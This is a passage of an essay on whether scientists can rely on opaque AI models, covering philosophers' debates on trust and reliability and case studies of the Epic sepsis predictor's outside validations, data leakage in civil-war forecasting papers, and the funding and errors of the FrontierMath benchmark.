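Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, thinks Koskinen asks too much. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), he first points out that many machine-learning models are not opaque. Anyone with the training can follow a small decision tree, for example. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age and blood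 pressure. These points narrow the problem, but they help less with photographs, where the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing by itself.

His main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works internally, down to every relevant element of the computation, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Nobody can take responsibility for a large network in the first sense, but its developers can in the second. If the second is all that the necessary trust view requires, Koskinen's third premise fails, because the fact that nobody fully understands a network no longer implies that nobody can take responsibility for it.

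Peters gives two examples to show that the first sense is too demanding. One is a three-year-old boy whose brain is more complicated than any existing AI system. His parents may not know why he does what he does, yet common moral and legal standards hold them responsible if he damages something. The example shows that people can be liable for something they don't understand. Koskinen is concerned with a different kind of responsibility, because a scientist who uses a model needs someone to vouch for its output. A father can pay for a window his son broke without vouching for the boy's account of how it broke.

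The other example is the scientist herself. Koskinen grants that researchers cannot be aware of all the assumptions behind their own work. If taking responsibility for a result required completely understanding the process that produced it, no researcher could take responsibility for her own conclusions, and nobody else could do so on her behalf. Peters considers this absurd. The example shows that complete understanding is too strict a standard, so Koskinen needs a weaker one that people can meet and opaque models cannot.

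Peters also worries that Koskinen's view gives companies an excuse. If nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque model, a developer might check it less thoroughly, even though the developer's own choices determine how it works. He wants developers and scientists to agree on how to measure a model's performance and audit it, and to disclose the assumptions behind its design. He thinks developers should explain why the model is reliable and suits its task, and independent bodies could check their explanations. He concedes that such arrangements may not yet be as thorough as those for human researchers.

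### Koskinen's answer and Peters's rejoinder

Koskinen replied in *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Peters quotes her main points and answers them in *Living with Uncertainty*. Both pieces appeared in spring 2024.

Koskinen separates moral and legal responsibility from what she calls informed epistemic responsibility, which is roughly the ability to answer for how a result came about. Developers who release a tool whose workings they cannot answer for are still morally responsible for releasing it, and in some cases legally responsible too, so the tool's opacity does not excuse them.

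She also sets a less demanding standard than complete understanding. Someone must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Otherwise, she says, nobody can guarantee that the value-laden choices along the way were acceptable. Human scientists can meet this standard because they can give their colleagues everything needed to judge whether a conclusion is valid. Explainable AI methods, which estimate after the fact what influenced a model's output, cannot provide all of that information.

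Peters replies that human classifiers offer no guarantee either, since irrelevant features can influence them without their noticing. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She justifies the diagnosis by pointing to the amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her past diagnoses. Most people would accept this justification, and a model with explainable AI can in principle supply a similar one by highlighting the parts of the scan that affected its output and reporting its training and accuracy.

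One of the methods he mentions, SHAP, adds the features of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each feature changes the output. Suppose the network that may have learned to recognise a scratched lens instead of particle decays is shown four photographs. It puts the probability of a decay at 10% for the one with neither a kink nor a scratch, 30% with only a kink, 80% with only a scratch, and 90% with both. The kink adds 20 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added after the scratch, an average of 15. The scratch adds 70 or 60, an average of 65. The scratch therefore accounts for 65 of the 80 points between the first photograph and the last, and the physicists would know that something was wrong. In practice the method usually assigns values to patches of the image, and a person has to recognise one of them as a scratch.

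Developers can also check the explanation by masking the scratch to see whether the output changes, comparing several explanation methods, or retraining the network without the suspicious feature. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof, and cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues on how to fool two of the best-known ones. He thinks a combination of methods can still provide strong evidence. He also proposes that trust comes in degrees, so that research based on opaque models might deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

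Peters is right that nobody can give guarantees. His comparison with the neuroradiologist is less convincing, because a second radiologist can look at the plaques and disagree with the diagnosis without knowing how the first one reached it. A SHAP value shows how much a feature influenced the network's output, but not whether the feature was a good reason for that output. Where experts recognise the highlighted features and know what they mean, Peters has largely answered Koskinen. But a network may be useful because it picks up patterns that no expert can interpret. If AlphaFold2's users knew which pairs of positions had most influenced a prediction, they still could not tell from those pairs whether the structure was correct. They would have to rely on the third item on the neuroradiologist's list, a record of past accuracy.

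### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that such a record can be enough. Goldman had earlier proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Under this view, people can know things by sight without knowing how their eyes work. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called their position computational reliabilism. It holds that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results.

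They list four kinds of evidence for this, which a weather simulation can illustrate:

- **Verification and validation.** To verify the program, its developers check that it solves its equations correctly, for example by running a simple case that they can also solve by hand. To validate it, they compare its forecasts with the weather that follows.
- **Robustness analysis.** They vary the assumptions or the starting data slightly. If a forecast storm disappears whenever they make a trivial change, they should not believe in it.
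- **A history of successes and failures.** They look at how the same techniques have performed in earlier programs.
- **Expert knowledge.** Meteorologists judge whether the simulation includes the physics that matters.

Much of this evidence is weaker for a trained network. There are no equations for what a cancer cell looks like, so verification can show that the training code does what its programmers intended, but not that the network has learned the right thing. Experts also have less to judge, because nobody wrote down which features the network uses. The toaster patch shows that classifiers can fail badly when someone changes a small part of the picture. Scientists therefore have to rely mostly on validation, which means testing the network on cases with known answers.

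Koskinen says that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque models, but don't distinguish trust from reliance or discuss who is responsible. She is right that their account leaves out the people, but it can easily include them. It requires the sources of evidence to be reliable themselves, and a validation test is reliable only if somebody competent chose the cases, kept the answers from the developers and reported the failures.

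### Trusting the people who ran the tests

In *Of opaque oracles* (*Synthese*, 2025), Jakob Ortmann of the University of Hannover argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it. He says they do need compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context where they want to use it, and researchers they can trust to have tested it adequately.

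In Ortmann's example, a biologist who uses AlphaFold2 needs the laboratories that supplied CASP's targets to have kept them secret, and the assessors to have scored the predictions honestly. She does not need John Jumper to understand how the model predicted her protein's structure. The laboratory staff and assessors understand what they did, can explain it on request, and would have betrayed their colleagues if they had cheated. Ortmann therefore accepts Koskinen's first premise and rejects her second.

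The history of measurement also counts against the second premise. In the 1840s, when nobody had a correct theory of heat, the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to find which thermometers to use at high temperatures. He built several of each type and compared them. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he preferred air. Scientists were entitled to use his air thermometers before anybody could have given them the full explanation, and this would still be true if Koskinen replied that physicists later learned what Regnault did not know.

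AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable example, though, because CASP regularly receives new secret answers and uses assessors whom the competitors did not choose. A model that forecasts something nobody has measured yet, or that only its developer has tested, does not meet Ortmann's conditions. His account has an advantage over simply declaring that opacity does not matter, because it implies that scientists should not rely on such a model.

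Philosophers also disagree about whether people can appropriately trust the models themselves. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) defends Baron's view that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have enough evidence from past cases. Fan objects that opacity makes these systems inappropriate to trust. Ortmann does not have to take sides, because he asks scientists to trust only the testers.

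Machery would reject the first premise of Koskinen's argument, because he denies that science needs trust as he defines it. But his account has much the same practical result, since the user of a network still has to look to the people who made or tested it.

### What 300 correct answers show

How much can testers learn without looking inside a model? Suppose its true error rate is p, and whether it gets one case wrong has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets n cases right in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is

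0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A model that is wrong at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. An evaluator who sees no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. With n cases and no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, so she would need about 3,000 error-free cases to lower it to 0.1%. A single error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

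The calculation does not use the model's weights, and would be the same for a thermometer or a clairvoyant. This is a strong point in favour of Ortmann and the reliabilists, but it depends on two assumptions about the cases.

One assumption is that the results for each photograph are independent. If the 300 photographs come in 30 batches of ten, and the network gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 tests. The limit is then about 9.5%.

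The limit she reported also holds only if later cases are of the same kind as those she tested. Suppose she drew all her photographs from the collection with the scratched lens, where the error rate is 1%. The physicists then install a new camera that takes a tenth of their photographs, and the network is wrong on 30% of those. The overall error rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, nearly four times the limit she reported, although she reported it correctly.

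A low average error rate can also hide a group of cases on which the model always fails. The physicists may have built the experiment to find a kind of decay that appears in only half a percent of the photographs. A network could miss every one of those decays and still have an error rate well below 1%. It could also pass the test, because a random sample of 300 photographs would contain no decays of that kind about 22% of the time.

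### Which cases are of the same kind?

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem for reliabilism. A single AlphaFold2 prediction belongs to several classes, such as all AlphaFold2 predictions, those for large proteins, and those for proteins whose shape changes when a drug binds to them. Each class has its own error rate. Reliabilism alone does not determine which rate the biologist should use, and CASP has measured only some of them.

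With most instruments, scientists who understand how they work can predict many of the conditions in which they will fail. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a physicist who knows that a thermometer contains mercury can say without a test that it will not work at −50 °C, even if it has given 300 perfect readings at room temperature. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large neural network. Its developers know what data they trained it on and may suspect that it will do badly on anything unusual, but they cannot say in advance what will count as unusual. Few people would have guessed that adding a small patch of colours to a street scene could make a network classify it as a toaster.

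This may be the best way to understand Duede's claim that deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, needs a new category in the philosophy of science. He accepts that scientists can have good grounds to believe a network is reliable, but argues that these differ from the grounds for trusting instruments or experts. The grounds for relying on an instrument include knowledge of how it works, as with the mercury in a thermometer. A network also can't give reasons or answer for its mistakes, as an expert can.

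Duede may exaggerate the novelty. Goldman already thought that a track record was perhaps a novice's best evidence about an expert, and blind tests provide a very thorough track record. But a novice who uses an expert's record also knows something about people. A doctor who reads adults' X-rays well is unlikely to make absurd mistakes with a child's, and she will usually say so if she is unsure. People have little such experience with networks, so the same record justifies less trust in them. AlphaFold2's confidence scores help because they flag many of its poor predictions, but researchers know how reliable the scores are only for the kinds of protein they have tested.

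### Is reliability enough?

Philosophers and computer scientists have continued to press both sides. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* defends the first two and so has to give up the third. Ortmann's account suggests giving up the second as well. Biologists can measure how often AlphaFold2 is right, but nobody knows whether it has learned principles or shortcuts. If a prediction counted as knowledge only when it followed from established principles, they could not tell whether AlphaFold2 had given them any knowledge.

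Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, answer Ortmann directly. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but say that science also aims at understanding, which people cannot acquire just by accepting a correct answer. When a scientist depends on a human expert, somebody in the community still understands the result and can be questioned about it, which may not be true of a model's output. They would still let people use results that nobody understands, just as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century, and still use lithium, without a complete explanation of how they work. They propose recording such findings in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood, and giving them priority for follow-up research.

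This is a good reason to keep studying why a prediction is correct, but it does not support Koskinen's second premise. She argued that nobody has rationally grounded trust in results from an opaque model, whereas Heidari and Mohseni accept that the results may be known and want something more. In their other argument, which is closer to hers, they point out that an AI system's accuracy so far does not guarantee that it will stay accurate in new domains, and that scientists need some way to check it that does not rely wholly on the system itself. Until scientists have a check that is independent of AI, they need people who understand the subject to do the checking.

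Other writers would extend trust to the systems. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent can be epistemically trustworthy if it is demonstrably competent and falsifiable and behaves virtuously, within an infrastructure that lets people trace and verify its claims. If this is trust in Baier's sense, Koskinen's argument fails at its first step, because a scientist could trust the model itself. But an evaluator's tests for accuracy and consistency do not show that a model can take responsibility for its statements or betray anyone. The proposal seems to describe something closer to well-founded reliance.

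How much a user should defer to a reliable model is a separate question. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses the view that the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. A familiar objection is that such deference is uncritical. This objection is serious for opaque models because users often need their own knowledge to recognize that a case is unlike those the model was tested on. A structural biologist who sets aside what she knows about her protein will not notice that AlphaFold2 has not accounted for the molecule bound to it.

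These replies refute Koskinen's second premise, because competent and honest testing can justify relying on a model that nobody understands. Her worry about responsibility still applies, but more narrowly. Testers can answer for the cases they tested, and developers for how they built and checked the model. Somebody, usually the user, must also decide whether a new case is similar enough to the tested ones. Others can ask the user to defend that decision, but the user has to make it without knowing which similarities affect the model's output.

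## A sepsis predictor and civil-war forecasts re-examined by outsiders

A record of past accuracy can justify relying on a model that nobody understands, but somebody has to compile that record. Outside assessors did this for AlphaFold2, but the makers of commercial tools often compile their own. Hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model depended on its maker's figures until researchers at one of them checked the model against their own patients. Published research ought to be safer to rely on because referees read it first. Two computer scientists tested how much this review helps by re-running published studies that forecast civil wars.

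### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, causes about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of US patients, released a tool meant to give earlier warning. Several times an hour, the tool calculates a risk score from each hospital patient's record, and a hospital can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

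The model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A statistician could easily follow such a formula, so the model was not essentially opaque. Outsiders could not inspect it because Epic treated it as proprietary.

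Epic's fact sheet gave the model a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale called AUC, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They identified sepsis from clinical signs in the records, such as failing organs, rather than from billing codes alone. By their definition, 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

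### What an AUC of 0.63 means

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 1, there are six possible pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in every pair except 4 and 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

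News reports often describe an AUC of 0.63 as being right 63% of the time. That is true of pairs of patients, but a nurse does not see patients in pairs. She sees an alert about one patient and wants to know whether it is correct, which also depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. Of every 1,000 stays in Michigan, 70 involved sepsis, and the model caught a third of these, or about 23. It raised alerts for 180. The share of alerts that were correct was therefore

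23 / 180 ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. An alert raised a patient's probability of having sepsis from 7% to 13%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to about 6%, because 47 of the 820 patients without one had sepsis too.

### Why the figures differed

Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign to charge for treatment. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. He thought billing codes were too imprecise about who had sepsis and when it began. Timing matters because a warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the sepsis. The Michigan team left out scores from after clinicians had intervened, which is hard to do with only a billing code and no time of onset.

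A later study at the same hospitals measured how much the timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the results for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers counted every score from the whole stay, the AUC was 0.87, higher than any on Epic's fact sheet. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.

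The likely explanation is that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Both go into the record, the model's score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already thought. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The figures do not prove this, because any predictor would do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a hospital, because either way doctors learned little from the model before they began to act.

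Results also varied between hospitals. The first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, in line with Epic's own figures.

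### Epic's reply and a second version

Epic objected to the 2021 study's alert threshold, saying a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the model miss more than 67% of cases. It would not change the AUC, which accounts for every possible threshold.

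Epic nevertheless rebuilt the model and released version 2 in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, each added to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Depending on the system, version 2 had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. This time the vendor's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right, though the only source Wong's team could cite for them was a video call with Epic staff. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a test for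 lactate (a chemical that builds up in the blood in sepsis), version 2 still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

Even so, most of the alerts would be false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but only one in five of its flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition was rare there. Staff who wanted to know which patients would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

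In this study, the alerts could have affected the results. The Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on whether doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to do both, a patient with failing organs would count as a sepsis case, and the alert would seem to have been right. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running version 2 during 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. For the same scores and patients, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official definitions, so a vendor could choose which figure to quote.

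The AUC of 0.89 was also partly due to easy comparisons. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. It is easy to give a patient with sepsis a higher score than someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate order, although excluding scores recorded after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

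Even with silent running, the definition misses patients whose sepsis every doctor overlooks. Nobody orders a culture or antibiotics for them, so they do not count as having sepsis, and if the model flags them, the alerts count as false. A warning would be most valuable for these patients, yet flagging them lowers the model's score. Physicians could review a sample of records by hand to see how often this happens, but that is slow work for hundreds of thousands of visits.

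### What hospitals know when they choose a model

In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 of its sepsis predictor, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Few of these organisations had published a test of the tool. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health in New York searched for outside evaluations of any of Epic's prediction tools from 2018 to August 2025 and found 22, covering 34 sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and recommend that hospitals do this testing.

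The 2021 study criticized the spread of confidential performance documents that no referee had seen. Since January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 has required makers of certified record systems to tell their customers what a predictive tool is for, what data they trained it on and how well it performed in tests. The rule does not require independent testing. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these disclosure requirements.

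Michigan's researchers were better placed than the auditors in Gujarat. Their hospital was Epic's customer and had nothing to gain from a flattering result. Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation and a university programme funded the 2024 study. The researchers could also test the model without permission to look inside it, because it had already stored a score for each patient and the hospital knew what had happened to the patient afterwards.

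### Forecasting civil wars

Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study why civil wars break out, with inputs such as a country's income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Starting in 2016, several papers reported that more complex machine-learning models could predict these wars far better, and that some models were almost perfect. A typical model was the random forest, which builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes.

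Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined the code to check whether these results held up. The two Princeton computer scientists searched 124 papers and found 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on data kept apart from the training data, and shared all their code and data. Only the four papers that claimed complex models beat logistic regression contained serious errors, and all four had appeared in leading political science journals. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

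All four errors were forms of data leakage, which CASP avoids by keeping its answers secret. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that tried to predict who would develop high blood pressure, using inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. A model can score very well that way, but a doctor would not have that information for a new patient who had not yet been diagnosed. The sepsis model had a related problem, because it received antibiotic orders in real use, but too late for its warning to help.

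Leakage can also occur when researchers prepare the data. David Muchlinski and colleagues, who published the first of the four papers in 2016, used a program to fill in missing values in their test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) explain in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their paper, that the program worked on the training and test data together, and that its inputs included whether a war had broken out. For example, if a country's figure for agricultural exports was missing for a peaceful year, the program would fill in a value typical of peaceful years in the training data, and the forest would then predict peace from that value. Over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the 2016 paper did not mention, so the forest was predicting mostly from values that the program had filled in using the outcome.

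This helped the random forest more than the competing models. The invented values for peaceful years clustered in a narrow band. A decision tree can learn that values inside the band indicate peace, but logistic regression can't, because raising an input always moves its predicted risk in the same direction.

Two of the other papers, one by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood and a later one by Yu Wang, had the same problem because they reused a dataset in which Muchlinski's team had already filled the gaps. The table gives the best AUC for each kind of model when Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the three studies, first as published and then with the gaps filled properly.

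| Study | Complex model, as published | Logistic regression, as published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

By 2019, three papers by different authors had favoured complex models. By Goldman's formula, the later two added little evidence, because anyone who reused the filled-in data was likely to get the same result whether or not complex models were better. The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, had a separate error, which was that its inputs included proxies for the outcome.

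The corrected figures leave open whether machine learning can forecast wars. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a test set missing 95% of its values is a poor test of any model, even with the gaps filled correctly. Wars are also rare, which makes every result uncertain. One of the papers without leakage tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, wide enough to include both a mediocre model and an excellent one. Nine of the 12 papers gave neither a confidence interval nor any other test of whether one model might have outperformed another by chance.

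### Leakage in other fields

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had found errors of this kind in their own disciplines. The 2023 paper listed 294 affected studies in 17 fields. The list on their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions.

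These totals can't be used to calculate an error rate for machine learning in science, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, and some of those reviews discuss a single faulty paper. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed errors like Muchlinski's. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their count a lower bound.

Publication in a prestigious journal is not much protection against leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that other papers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in it.

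### What referees can check

Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught the civil-war errors by reading the papers. Journals often do not require authors to share code or data during review, and referees who receive them rarely have time to re-run the analysis. Referees can judge the method as the paper describes it, but they usually take the authors' word that the code matches the description.

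Published critics also missed the error. In 2019 two critiques of Muchlinski's paper appeared, one of them by Wang. Muchlinski's team replied and revised their code, but the faulty step remained, and Wang used the filled-in data for his own comparison. These critics had the expertise and the files to find the error, but they were examining other parts of the analysis.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors answer 21 questions about possible leakage, such as why each input is legitimate. A false or careless answer could still falsely reassure a referee, who would need the code and data to check it. But a researcher who has to explain in writing how she filled in missing values in her test data may notice the leakage herself.

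An expert reading the sepsis model's code might have seen antibiotics among the inputs and guessed at its main weakness, but only patient records could show that the AUC was 0.87 for the whole stay and 0.53 before the first blood culture. Code also cannot show whether a model will work at a hospital with more cancer patients than the hospitals that supplied its training data. Hospitals can answer both questions by testing the model on new data from their own patients, which they collect every day.

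New data would expose most leakage in civil-war forecasts too, since nobody can use wars that haven't happened yet to fill in missing figures. But political scientists might wait decades for enough wars to tell a good model from a slightly better one, so they depend much more on someone reading the code. Patient-data studies are easier to repeat on new cases but harder to inspect, because hospitals cannot publish their records. Readers of the 2021 validation had to trust its figures until other hospitals, and a second study in Michigan, tested the model again.

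Kapoor and Narayanan do not see these failures as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan writes that he has made several such errors in his applied work and expects to make another.

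## Language-model benchmarks and the bodies that run them

A scientist who wants a language model (the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write code or check a derivation has dozens to choose from and rarely has time to try them all. She usually looks at benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models by running them on it. Most readers of the scores never see the tasks, and many don't know who wrote or paid for them.

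### FrontierMath's sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the answer is usually a number or formula that a program can check. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret to keep them out of the text that companies use to train their models.

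Epoch AI did not disclose at first that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the benchmark was announced in November and received permission before OpenAI launched its o3 model in December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until it published *Clarifying*.

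Many of the mathematicians had not known either. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits it should have done so more systematically. Most had believed only Epoch would use their work, according to a post that The Decoder cites.

By then OpenAI had published its own FrontierMath score for o3. Epoch had no part in that test and was still assembling a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, it could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would also inflate the score. In CASP, developers can't use the answers for training or for choosing between versions because the answers are unpublished.

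### What the held-out problems show

Epoch later held back some of the material from OpenAI. The benchmark now had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, and Epoch had published 12 of these 350 as samples. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237. It also had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, with their solutions.

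If OpenAI's models benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company had. The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
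| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 result, and said that neither gap for GPT-5.4 was statistically significant. The Tier 4 results are reassuring because they are the opposite of what cheating would produce. The result for Tiers 1–3 is less informative than it sounds, because there were only 53 held-out problems. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from −5 to +25 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the others, which could be checked by seeing whether models from companies with no access to any of the solutions show the same gap.

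In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI also had the text of the held-out problems and could in principle have solved them itself. Testing creates another risk because the evaluator has to send the questions to the model. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so it entered even the held-out Tier 4 problems on OpenAI's service. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, when it tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it used another company's servers for data security. An evaluator can do this only if the developer lets others run its model.

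### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

Errors like these mostly make a model look worse than it is, because the grader rejects a correct answer. In one public problem, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the printed question was wrong. Tiers 1–3 contained 128 of the faulty problems. If every fault had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored only about 57% there, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would have been close to the maximum. Some of the faults were probably less damaging. Still, anyone who concluded from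 the old scores that the best models could solve about half of these problems was underestimating the models.

The correction counts partly in Epoch's favour. Epoch looked for errors, warned readers a month before it had finished, published the number it found and left the old version online. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar, so a scientist who had used the benchmark only to pick the best model would probably have picked well.

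But mathematicians had vetted these problems, and Epoch had been publishing scores based on them for a year and a half. Secrecy probably helped keep the errors from being found. Outsiders could read only 12 problems, so they couldn't notice that so many of the others were wrong, and they can't check the corrected version either. CASP avoids this difficulty by keeping its answers secret only until the test is over.

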